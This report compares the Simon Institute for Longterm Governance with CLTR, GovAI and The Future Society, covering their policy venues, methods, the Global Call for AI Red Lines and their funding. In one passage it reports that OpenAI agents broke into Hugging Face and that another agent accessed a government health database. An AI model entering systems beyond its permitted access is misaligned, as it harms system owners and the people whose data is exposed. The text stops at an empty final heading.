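# The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance compared with other longtermist policy organizations

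## What are the four organizations, and where does each try to shape policy?

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI) is a think tank in Geneva that works on the international governance of artificial intelligence, mainly through the United Nations. It grew out of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Longtermists worry about global catastrophic risks, which could cause serious harm worldwide, and most of all about existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI. Over about the past decade, a small number of organizations have tried to bring such risks to governments' attention. This report compares SI with three of them: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) in London, the Centre for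 the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began in Oxford, and The Future Society (TFS), which works in the United States and Europe.

Maxime Stauffer and Konrad Seifert founded SI in 2021. They met while studying international relations, and in 2015 they started a Geneva group for effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)* (Stauffer and Seifert, 2021) explains that the name honours Herbert Simon, the political scientist and economist who studied how people decide with limited mental resources. In a 2022 review of its first year, SI reported that Seifert was its only full-time worker and that Stauffer gave it at most 60 percent of his time because the University of Geneva paid his salary. SI first worked on catastrophic risk in general, but since 2023 it has worked on AI.

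CLTR is a little older. Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther left senior jobs in the British civil service in November 2019 to set it up, according to the magazine Prospect. It was first called Alpenglow. Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, a profile for prospective donors, lists three areas of work: extreme risks from AI, extreme biological risks, and how governments manage risk of any kind. CLTR is the only one of the four that still covers more than AI.

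GovAI began at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre that has since closed, and became an independent nonprofit in 2021. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the executive director, Ben Garfinkel, dates the founding to about ten years earlier, when the most impressive AI systems could beat people at Go and at some Atari games but had little practical use. GovAI is mostly a research organization. Its research team grew from 11 to 17 people during 2025, and their subjects ran from the risk of AI-assisted bioterrorism to whether a data center costs less to build in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States. (On the team's provisional estimate, the total costs are similar.)

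TFS, the oldest of the four, started in 2014 at the Harvard Kennedy School and is now an independent nonprofit. It too works on AI governance, particularly European law and international meetings on AI.

### Who uses the longtermist label

Stauffer and Seifert put "longterm governance" in SI's name as a first step toward establishing it as a field of study and practice. They thought that stating their values openly would help them find allies and make it harder to drift into projects that had little to do with those values. They also judged that concern for future generations was already acceptable in international politics, as the UN's sustainability agenda suggested, so a focus on the long-term future would look unusual but not strange. They kept the effective altruism (EA) name off the institute to avoid reputational risk, politicization and trouble for other EA projects.

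The other three describe themselves differently. Despite its name, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) says on its website that its vision is a safe and flourishing world with high resilience to extreme risks, and it warns of risks greater than the pandemic "within our lifetimes". GovAI aims to help people in government, industry and civil society make good decisions as advanced AI arrives, and Garfinkel supports this aim by citing changes already under way in software, security and daily life. TFS says it wants better governance of AI. Someone who cares only about people now alive could accept all of these aims. The label "longtermist" is therefore a better description of the background of some of the founders and the source of much of the money than of what these organizations tell officials.

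SI itself has moved in this direction. In 2022, its vision was for governments and multilateral organizations (those in which many states act together) to take proper account of future generations' interests. *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, a profile by the Geneva-based digital policy observatory Digital Watch, describes SI as a think tank that fosters "international cooperation on governing transformative technologies" and concentrates on "frontier AI diplomacy" (frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems). That description does not mention future generations.

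SI's turn to AI in 2023 also reversed an earlier position. In SI's 2022 review, the founders said they would work on risk governance in general and leave specific threats such as AI or engineered pathogens to others, except when introducing specialists to a particular policy audience. They thought a general approach suited international discussion better and kept SI from looking partisan. Digital Watch attributes the change to SI's recognition that AI is among the most consequential technologies of our time. The UN's calendar probably contributed too, since SI wanted to be useful to diplomats and member states were by then preparing to negotiate an agreement that would cover AI.

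### Four venues

The organizations differ most clearly in which institution each tries to influence. CLTR focuses on the UK government, which its founders knew from the inside. It works on the national risk assessment, biosecurity, and the safety of AI systems, all of which are the responsibility of particular ministries and officials. CLTR argues on its website that modern governments permanently put the urgent before the important.

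CLTR also works on international questions. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a submission to a British consultation by Mercer, the philosopher Toby Ord and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, proposes "light structures and processes" through which UN member states could address extreme risks. It suggests that Britain begin with like-minded countries such as Australia, Japan and New Zealand, and treat the arrangement as a stepping stone to a formal treaty, backed by resolutions of the UN Security Council. CLTR shares this goal with SI but pursues it through the British government.

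GovAI has expanded its presence in the cities where people make decisions about frontier AI. In 2025 it opened a new London office and ran its fellowship in both London and Washington for the first time, and it plans a larger presence in Washington. It also reaches AI companies more directly than the other three organizations do. GovAI reports a growing number of requests for expert input from government bodies and from companies writing their safety and security policies. These company policies matter more because American law requires little of developers. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

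TFS has worked mainly in the European Union, which has a binding general law on AI, the AI Act. Neither the UN nor the US federal government has one at present. In the summer of 2026 the EU postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, although its transparency rules took effect on August 2. TFS also works in international forums, including the series of AI summits that Britain began in 2023.

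SI works at the UN in Geneva and New York, and its agenda follows a series of UN decisions. In September 2021, Secretary-General António Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, a report with 69 proposals for renewing international cooperation. The report explicitly mentioned existential risk and future generations, and SI counted 17 of the proposals as directly relevant to longtermist goals. One result was the Summit of the Future, first planned for 2023 and held in September 2024. There, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology and AI in which they committed to creating two new bodies. The General Assembly created both through a resolution in August 2025.

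The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) consists of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI for member states. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it, and it presented its first report in July 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others discuss the subject. It first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, and will meet again in New York in May 2027. Neither body can make rules. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's chairs declined even to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicize its evidence.

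### Is the UN the right place?

SI's founders, Stauffer and Seifert, made their case for the UN in 2021. Catastrophic risks cross borders. Some, such as nuclear war, arise from relations between states, and others, such as pandemics, call for coordinated oversight and response. Reducing these risks is a global public good. Every country benefits no matter who pays, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Stauffer and Seifert therefore argued that global coordination was necessary, and that national efforts alone would keep running into national security concerns.

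The founders also made two practical points. First, almost every government has a mission in Geneva, so an organization there can speak to most of the world's states without leaving the city, and the founders expected that "what happens in Geneva ripples back to national governments". Second, the existing longtermist policy groups worked on the United States and Britain, and marginally on the EU, while hardly anyone worked on the UN. One more small organization could therefore add the most by working on the UN, even if the UN were a weak institution.

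In a 2022 comment on SI's review of its first year, Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster in the EA movement, wrote that his starting assumption was of a "decidedly mediocre" UN without much relevance, and that he did not know how far to defer to SI's founders on the question. As evidence, he noted that New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was not a UN product. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapons and meets in Geneva, has a tiny budget, and the United States is often reluctant to work through UN structures. He also disputed SI's premise that no country could deal with any key risk alone and that broad international cooperation was therefore essential. He suggested that if the United States, China and perhaps Britain decided against an AI arms race, the world might already be in a decent position on AI.

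SI did not answer these points in detail. Its founders had said in the review that they would defend their choice of the UN in a separate post, and they told Sempere that a long response was not the best use of their time. Sempere still thought funding SI made sense as a bet with a small chance of a large payoff. He later regretted holding a young organization to a standard he called "in some sense inhuman", though he did not think he had been exactly wrong.

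The history of arms control supports Sempere only in part. Two states could settle New START between themselves because they owned nearly all the weapons it covered. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had to bind countries that did not yet have the bomb. The great powers had to agree first, and multilateral institutions then turned their agreement into a nearly universal rule. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva in 1967, the General Assembly endorsed the finished text the next year, and almost every state has since joined.

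The budget of the Biological Weapons Convention is weaker evidence about the UN's competence than it seems, because the convention's member states decide what to pay. The sum reflects their interest in the treaty at least as much as the UN's competence. This doesn't help SI much, though, because an organization that works through the UN depends on that interest.

AI seems to resemble both kinds of treaty problem. According to the UN Scientific Panel's first report, the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. These two governments could therefore do most of what is needed about the development of the strongest systems, as Sempere supposed. They could do less about what happens after release, particularly when Chinese developers publish models that anyone can download and run.

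The first Global Dialogue gave both sides evidence. CADE, a civil society project on digital governance, reports in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* that the meeting drew more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. No other AI forum has included so many governments, and some experts at a Brookings Institution discussion that month saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence global AI governance. But many of these governments had priorities other than preventing catastrophe. In the consultations before the meeting, Tanner and colleagues report, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. An organization that goes to the UN to reduce extreme risks therefore has to deal with states that ask first for computers, skills and access.

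The United States and China, which have most of the computing power, were meanwhile setting up their own groups elsewhere. The United States sent a White House adviser to Geneva to speak at working level, and put its effort into Pax Silica, a group of states it leads that aims to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. China gathered 29 signatures for its own World AI Cooperation Organization at its July conference in Shanghai. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the General Assembly would produce anything substantial unless the two countries first cooperated on some specific issue.

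UN officials were hardly more hopeful. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported from Geneva that Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunication agency, thought binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the present climate. Some of his colleagues placed their hopes in technical standards, which companies may follow to gain market access even when no treaty requires them to. Chinese institutions are already very active in developing these standards.

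Speed is another difficulty, which Sempere did not raise. In 2021 Seifert expected most of SI's impact to come five to twenty years later. The Dialogue promised in the Global Digital Compact first met almost two years after the Compact was adopted, and the General Assembly has so far authorized only one more meeting. The UN Scientific Panel reports that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would have doubled three to five times between the Compact's adoption and the Dialogue's first meeting.

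Britain has now proposed a quicker route. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on November 30, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), that Prime Minister Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The G20 brings together the largest economies, including the United States and China. Burnham wants agreement on four guardrails: people must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The urgency came partly from a warning by the government's AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace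 human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Here a national government is seeking international rules outside the UN, in a forum that includes all three of the countries Sempere named. This counts in favour of his view, and also of CLTR's choice of venue, since a group with good contacts in Whitehall is now close to an international negotiation. But a smaller forum does not remove the main obstacle, the rivalry between the United States and China that has held back the UN. Krasodomski (2026) warns in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, that Britain needs both governments on board. The G20's most recent text on the subject, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), issued in North Carolina in September, opens with productivity, competitiveness and industrial growth.

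Most states also have no seat of their own in the G20. If its members agreed on a Manchester Compact, someone would have to persuade the remaining governments to accept rules they had not helped write. Those governments have missions in Geneva, so SI's choice to work there would look better then than it does now.

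## How do their methods differ?

In 2021, most longtermist organizations worked by producing information about catastrophic risks. When Stauffer and Seifert launched SI that year, they put five groups in this category, including Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They described SI's job as helping officials absorb the information. Alpenglow, later renamed CLTR, and a group of British parliamentarians concerned with future generations seemed closer to SI's approach because they already helped policymakers understand such risks.

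SI's approach draws on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality. People lack the time, attention and memory to compare every option, so they settle for one that seems good enough. If diplomats work this way, another report on engineered pandemics may change nothing, since few of them will have time to read it. SI's founders therefore wanted to improve how officials handle evidence, uncertainty and rare but extreme dangers. They expected this to lead to better institutions and policy agendas.

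This reasoning has a gap, because a delegate can understand a risk well and still vote as the foreign ministry instructs. The founders' partial answer was that people in Geneva also influence their governments at home.

### Training, dinners and introductions

SI began by finding out what its audience needed. Its founders held more than 50 interviews with policymakers and researchers before the launch, and SI interviewed 28 experts to prepare training for a UN forum in July 2021. In its 2022 review, SI reported that many policy actors understood the distribution of risks even less well than it had expected. These policy actors asked why anyone should focus on unlikely disasters when so many current events looked dangerous. SI found it easier to start from COVID-19, which everyone remembered, and explain how a pandemic could be worse.

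One of SI's first training tools was a three-hour tabletop exercise about governing an outbreak of an engineered pathogen. It was hard to run because diplomats had to give up a large part of a working day, and many would have needed security clearance to take part. SI concluded that it should go where diplomats already met instead of inviting them to its own events.

SI also ran workshops to bring researchers and officials together. SI and CSER held one online over two days, with about 30 people. Half were existential risk researchers, and half worked on risk management in international organizations. According to SI, the UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council said afterwards that they wanted to understand catastrophic risks better.

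Private dinners served a similar purpose. When biosecurity researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute came to Geneva in November 2021 for a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention, SI arranged a dinner for them with senior people from national delegations and international organizations. SI spent $6,000 to $7,000 on the dinner, including staff time, and reported that a grantmaker in longtermist biosecurity would have paid about $50,000 for it. That figure is one sympathetic funder's opinion of what the contacts were worth, and it isn't evidence that any delegation changed its position.

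For its first year, SI reported 18 events, 504 attendees and a database of 270 key contacts. Not all the attendees were officials. At least five of the ten talks SI listed were for EA groups or longtermist research centres.

SI now teaches diplomats about AI. Digital Watch lists a three-part briefing series for missions in Geneva, courses in English and French for missions in New York, and sessions on narrower subjects such as the governance of computing power. SI also gives live demonstrations of AI systems. The demonstrations suit Herbert Simon's theory because delegates can watch a system complete a task instead of studying tables of test scores.

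SI has also run workshops for people negotiating the design of the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and it advises individual officials in private. This help probably gets more attention than a general course, because a delegate who has to respond to a draft within days can use expert advice immediately.

In 2021, the founders planned to make no policy recommendations and run no advocacy campaigns for the foreseeable future. In 2022, SI said it would offer policy ideas only together with subject experts. It wanted to avoid doing harm and thought longtermists had few robust proposals for the international level. By 2024, however, SI was commenting on successive drafts of the Global Digital Compact, and in 2025 it recommended designs for the two new UN bodies. It also took up research on institutional design, although in 2022 it had planned to build a research team only if it received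 far more money than it was asking for.

Seifert wrote in 2021 that SI's advocacy would probably become more concrete as it gained experience and influence. The UN negotiations must also have made its advocacy more concrete, because delegates who ask for help with a text usually want to know what it should say.

### Advice, research and coalitions

CLTR routinely makes recommendations and tries to propose steps that officials can actually take. From its office in Whitehall, it offers the government "extra hands". It draws partly on the way private companies manage risk. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page on CLTR lists its methods as expert advice, workshops, red-teaming of policy decisions, and help with placing experts in government. Red-teaming means looking for ways a plan could fail before the government adopts it, such as how an attacker might get around a proposed safeguard.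 In a placement, an outside specialist works temporarily inside a government body. This also addresses the shortage of attention that concerned SI, because the department gains someone who already knows the subject and does not have to train its own staff first.

The submission on Britain's National Resilience Strategy that Mercer co-wrote, in response to a government request for views, is a public example of the advisory method. Many academic papers stop at arguing that extreme risks deserve more attention, but the submission also recommended which countries Britain should approach first and what sort of treaty it should work toward. CLTR sees Britain as a place to test policies that other countries might copy, so it hopes that changes to British policy will influence other countries. Most advice of this kind stays private, however, and outsiders can seldom compare what CLTR recommended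 with what a department did.

GovAI spends more of its effort on original research. For example, its annual report describes a simple model that GovAI's Luca Righetti built in 2025 to estimate the risk that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. AI companies already test their systems for this ability, but a minister cannot tell from the results how worried to be, so Righetti's model turns them into estimates of risk. He assumed that AI increased by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and that it also helped them plan an attack. Using historical cases and expert estimates, he concluded that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent.

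That increase means about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the extra 0.85 percentage points of risk gives roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the estimate depends heavily on rare but extremely deadly epidemics. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reached similar median estimates, though with high uncertainty.

Estimates like these can help a company or regulator decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. GovAI gives AI companies feedback on their safety frameworks, which are policies that define unacceptable levels of risk and explain how the companies will stay below them. It also criticizes the companies. In a 2025 paper, it raised concerns about frameworks that allow weaker safeguards in response to competitors' releases. GovAI staff sometimes help write the rules. Markus Anderljung, for example, was a vice-chair in the drafting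 of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

The other half of GovAI's model is training. Fellows spend three months on a supervised research project of their choice and attend seminars with experts. In 2025, GovAI ran cohorts in London in January and July, and its first Washington cohort in October. Garfinkel's introduction to the annual report gives 74 fellows, while the chapter on training gives 81. GovAI received 18,000 applications, which is more than 220 per place on either count.

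GovAI also supported 15 research scholars on one-year visits and lent some staff to Britain's technology department and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. It expected about 100 fellows in 2026 and planned a new track for people in communications, operations and similar work. Training people is a slow way to influence policy, and GovAI cannot control where its fellows go, but it can work even if officials never read GovAI's papers.

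The Future Society (TFS) puts more weight on bringing groups together and drafting policy from their discussions. Its main event is the Athens Roundtable, which met in London on December 4, 2025, with more than 140 participants. TFS's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a closed session there for 76 experts from 16 countries, including people from AI companies, government safety institutes, the OECD and UNESCO. In small groups, they named risks that nobody should ever permit, then discussed how to define and enforce a prohibition and measure compliance. TFS transcribed and anonymized the discussion, analyzed it with the help of a software platform, and published the ideas that had notable support.

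In the session's discussion of losing control of AI, for example, participants considered a ban on systems that update themselves in real time. They recognized that this would be difficult because AI already helps to train other AI, so any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary, and because no universal limit could work without the United States and China. A more modest recommendation was that regulators check whether companies follow their published safety policies.

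The Future Society says the recommendations do not represent a full consensus. It also had considerable influence over what the group appeared to think, because it helped set the questions and wrote up the answers.

### Quiet advice or public pressure

SI, CLTR and GovAI rely mainly on an insider strategy, seeking influence by working with officials who trust them, rather than an outsider strategy of public pressure. Seifert defended SI's choice in a debate with Michael Aird in the comments on SI's 2021 launch announcement.

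Seifert cited evidence, especially from the United States, that a campaign's budget did not correlate with its success, but an advocate's connections and knowledge of institutions did. This is weaker support for insider work than it may seem, because the effect of money could be hard to detect if opposing campaigns both spend heavily, and connections and knowledge also help people who run public campaigns. Seifert said the comparison between the two strategies could deserve more scrutiny.

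His argument about timing was better. Public pressure is useful once someone has worked out a good proposal that only needs a push. Before then, it may lead to a bad policy, because politicians under pressure want to show that they are doing something and often choose whatever looks best at that moment. Campaigners may also be unable to change direction when they learn more.

Aird answered that campaigns can also create the opening for a policy. He guessed that public advocacy on climate change had done this, because some people now vote partly on the issue and politicians know it. He thought marches and protests had done the same for civil rights. Seifert replied that SI dealt mostly with international civil servants, who have no voters. Aird pointed out that UN delegates answer to governments, many of which answer to voters. He thought public opinion had affected some countries' positions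 on nuclear weapons treaties.

Aird also suggested a middle course, in which an organization privately recommends specific policies to the few people who can adopt them, and gave Alpenglow as an example. He leaned toward insider strategies, and tentatively thought that some longtermists had been wrong to start public campaigns without more analysis.

Much of their disagreement depends on how much time is left. Seifert accepted that someone with only one chance might as well try public advocacy. He also admitted that SI could do little about a catastrophe that came very soon, because established institutions would not trust a new organization until it had lasted for a while. Both men liked a portfolio in which some groups prepare for opportunities soon and others for much later ones. SI has now reached the start of the five-to-twenty-year period in which Seifert expected it to have most of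 its impact.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

TFS turned to public pressure in 2025 with the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which it runs with the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). The lead organizers are Niki Iliadis of TFS and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA. The call asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international prohibitions for AI, with robust enforcement.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, dates the launch to September 22, 2025, and describes two kinds of prohibition. Some would restrict what people do with AI, such as using it for mass surveillance, and others would restrict how a system can behave, whatever its user wants. For instance, a developer might have to show before release that a model would refuse to help with biological weapons even when someone tried to trick it.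 According to the post, developers of many current language models probably could not show this. Strictly applying such a rule could keep most of today's leading models off the market, which helps explain why governments might sign a general statement but resist the details.

More than 200 people and 50 organizations had signed at the launch, and the totals later passed 300 and 90. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and several Chinese research institutes. SI, CLTR and GovAI are not on the list of organizations. They may have disagreed with the call, or they may have been careful, since organizations that advise officials privately have reason to avoid public demands. The Future Society's *Press Room* lists coverage of the campaign by NBC on launch day, by Forbes two days later and by the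 BBC in October.

By Seifert's standard, the call came too early. It endorses no specific red lines and leaves the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. The organizers suggested that states endorse some first red lines at India's AI summit in February 2026, then agree on a clearer list at the Global Dialogue in July. By the end of the year, the General Assembly could invite negotiations, or a group of willing states could start them. Even under this plan, treaty talks would only have been starting at the end of 2026, while the call asked for an agreement with working enforcement by then.

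The campaign's organizers also report contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries and six workshops in five countries within six months, including the closed session in London. They say the same six areas of risk came up independently at each workshop, among them biological and other mass-casualty weapons, loss of control and the safety of children. But people who attend a workshop on red lines are likely to already know the risks usually proposed, so this is only modest evidence of agreement among governments. The workshops seem to have influenced the campaign's text. A London recommendation that companies assess the effects on children's rights before releasing AI products for children now appears in very similar words among the campaign's examples.

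At the Global Dialogue in July 2026, Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. Global Partners Digital (2026) also urged the co-chairs to put red lines into the official outcome, and CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* records a request for specific prohibitions, including one on social scoring. However, CADE's list of recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary did not include red lines and consisted mainly of inequality in access to AI, capacity-building, human rights and cooperation.

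The organizers had also hoped that the UN Scientific Panel would publish a brief on red lines. The panel's chairs, Bengio and Ressa, had both signed the call, but as chairs they declined to recommend any policies.

AI safety became much more prominent at the UN that September. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026). The number of General Assembly statements that mentioned AI rose from five to 128 in four years, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

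It is hard to say how much of this was due to the campaign. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and on the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that another OpenAI agent had accessed a government health database. These incidents probably got more of ministers' attention than any list of signatures. They also gave advocates the kind of opening that Seifert and Aird had discussed, which neither insiders nor campaigners had created.

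The United States refused to agree. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The United States and China did make a narrow deal on AI incidents, but the campaign had asked for much more.

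Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that on November 23, 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The campaign's deadline was then just over five weeks away. The framework Guterres requested was looser than a set of prohibitions, and he gave governments almost eleven months longer to produce it.

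## Who pays for them?

Most of the known money behind this work comes from two private sources. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, recommends grants funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Both also support a lot of AI risk work outside these four organizations.

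### SI's slow start

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI) received about CHF 144,000 ($156,000) in its first year, according to its 2022 review. It signed agreements for CHF 50,000 with the Swiss government's international law division for a project on governing existential risk, and for CHF 30,000 with the Geneva Science-Policy Interface for its pandemic exercise. Private donors gave about CHF 68,000. With a $46,000 grant from EA Funds, these items come to roughly CHF 190,000, which is more than SI received, perhaps because some of the agreed money had not yet arrived.

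SI sent six proposals totaling about $600,000 to EA Funds, a group of funds that distribute donations from EA supporters, and received less than 8 percent of that. SI attributed this to its ambitious, public plans and its limited record of working with policymakers while avoiding harm. The funders also found an organization harder to judge than two individuals, and worried that it would be harder to shut down if it failed. One of the funds, the EA Infrastructure Fund, therefore paid for a minimal version of SI and planned to review the results after March 2022. Founders Pledge thought SI was promising but had too short a record to recommend, and SFF rejected an application without comment.

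SI also agreed not to seek any other grant above CHF 100,000 until March 2022. It described this as a way to coordinate with funders who shared its values, but the agreement also limited what SI could raise elsewhere while those funders were giving it very little. From September 2021, SI put fundraising aside and concentrated on its work. In his comment on the review, Sempere thought EA Funds did not really trust SI's judgment and wanted to see results first.

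In 2022, SI asked for $650,000 to employ both founders full time for two years, $4.3 million to build a team that would work on *Our Common Agenda* until 2025, or $8.6 million to add specialists in biosecurity and AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) recommended $381,000, and the FTX Future Fund awarded $820,000. Together, the two amounts were almost double SI's smallest request. But the Future Fund's money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders, and FTX collapsed that November. It is unclear how much of the award SI received, or whether it had to return any, so it should not count as income.

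SI's largest known grant came after it turned to AI. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,461,194 over two years, and Longterm Wiki's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance — General Support*, an entry in an online grant database, dates this to April 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $364,000 for SI, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $400,000. If Longterm Wiki's date is right, the two-year grant ran out around April 2026, and SI has needed a renewal or replacement this year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to announce its 2026 recommendations in the fall, totaling $20 million to $40 million across all recipients.

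Open Philanthropy categorized its grant to SI under potential risks from advanced AI. Its page describes SI as an institute that reduces global catastrophic risks and promotes "agency for present and future generations", while Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, describes the same grant as support for cooperation on governing frontier AI. SI turned to AI before this grant, so the money didn't directly cause the shift. Still, founders who had struggled to raise money for general risk governance must have noticed what donors cared about. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the 89 organizations in that year's SFF round by subject and found that 86 percent of the money went to AI.

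### The other three

CLTR found large donors sooner than SI. The *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $885,000 for CLTR in a year when SI relied on small grants. CLTR got $908,000 in the next round. In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed $769,000 for CLTR from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit that Tallinn co-founded, and about $804,000 from Tallinn himself. Most of Tallinn's share was a $577,000 advance, which replaced a recommendation of $60,000.

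In 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended £4 million for CLTR over three years. It also offered to match what CLTR raised from others, up to another £3 million.

GovAI names its 2025 funders as Coefficient Giving, SFF, Longview Philanthropy (which advises large donors) and people who gave through two donation platforms. Open Philanthropy made three grants to GovAI that year, reportedly worth $4,241,613 in total. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) lists the largest part, $2.8 million for research and training. SFF recommended $756,000, but $696,000 of that depended on other donors giving too.

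GovAI's annual report lists no AI company or government as a donor, but it states no rule against taking their money. Such a rule would be useful for an organization that advises both. GovAI depended on EA charities for administration as well as funds. SFF sent its 2021 grant through the Centre for Effective Altruism and its 2023 grant through the Effective Ventures Foundation. GovAI calls 2025 its first full year as an independent organization.

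TFS has received the smallest sums from SFF. The *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists $84,000 for TFS. It received another $376,000 in the 2023 round (nearly all from the Future of Life Institute), $97,000 in 2024 and $336,000 in 2025. TFS probably has other income, since $97,000 would hardly pay for a small staff, let alone an annual conference.

| Organization | Funder | Amount | Date | Term |
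|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI | EA Funds | $46,000 | 2021 | Review after March 2022 |
| SI | Swiss government | CHF 50,000 | 2021–22 | One project |
| SI | Geneva Science-Policy Interface | CHF 30,000 | 2021–22 | One project |
| SI | SFF | $381,000 | 2022 | None stated |
| SI | FTX Future Fund | $820,000 (payment unclear) | 2022 | Unclear |
| SI | Open Philanthropy | $1,461,194 | 2024 | Two years |
| SI | SFF | $364,000 | 2024 | None stated |
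| SI | SFF | $400,000 | 2025 | None stated |
| CLTR | SFF | $885,000 | 2021 | None stated |
| CLTR | SFF | $908,000 | 2022 | None stated |
| CLTR | SFF, including the Future of Life Institute | About $1,573,000 | 2023 | None stated |
| CLTR | Open Philanthropy | £4,000,000, plus a match of up to £3,000,000 | 2024 | Three years |
| CLTR | SFF | $1,083,000 | 2024 | None stated |
| CLTR | SFF | $565,000, of which $38,000 needs a match | 2025 | None stated |
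| GovAI | SFF | $591,000 | 2021 | None stated |
| GovAI | SFF | $5,000 | 2023 | None stated |
| GovAI | Open Philanthropy | $4,241,613 in three grants | 2025 | Unclear |
| GovAI | SFF | $756,000, of which $696,000 needs a match | 2025 | None stated |
| TFS | SFF | $84,000 | 2022 | None stated |
| TFS | SFF, including the Future of Life Institute | $376,000 | 2023 | None stated |
| TFS | SFF | $97,000 | 2024 | None stated |
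| TFS | SFF | $336,000 | 2025 | None stated |

The table leaves out small private donations, Longview's support for GovAI, any paid work for governments or international bodies, and some SFF rounds, including the first of 2023. The SFF figures are recommendations, and SFF warns that Tallinn may not complete a grant if it proves too difficult to arrange.

### Grants are not budgets

Open Philanthropy's grants average about $731,000 a year for SI and $1.7 million a year for CLTR, or 2.3 times as much. Adding the average of the 2024 and 2025 SFF recommendations raises the figures to about $1.1 million and $2.5 million but hardly changes the ratio. CLTR therefore seems to be better funded, but these figures don't show either organization's total budget.

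GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost double the year before. About 60 percent went to staff and fellows, and about 20 percent to facilities and equipment, including the one-off cost of fitting out the London office. Its three Open Philanthropy grants and the full SFF recommendation would cover only 42 percent of its 2025 spending, even if GovAI used all the money within the year. The June grant alone would cover less than a quarter. Grants may arrive in instalments or pay for later years, so a yearly average doesn't show what an organization had to spend in any particular year.

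### Shared donors

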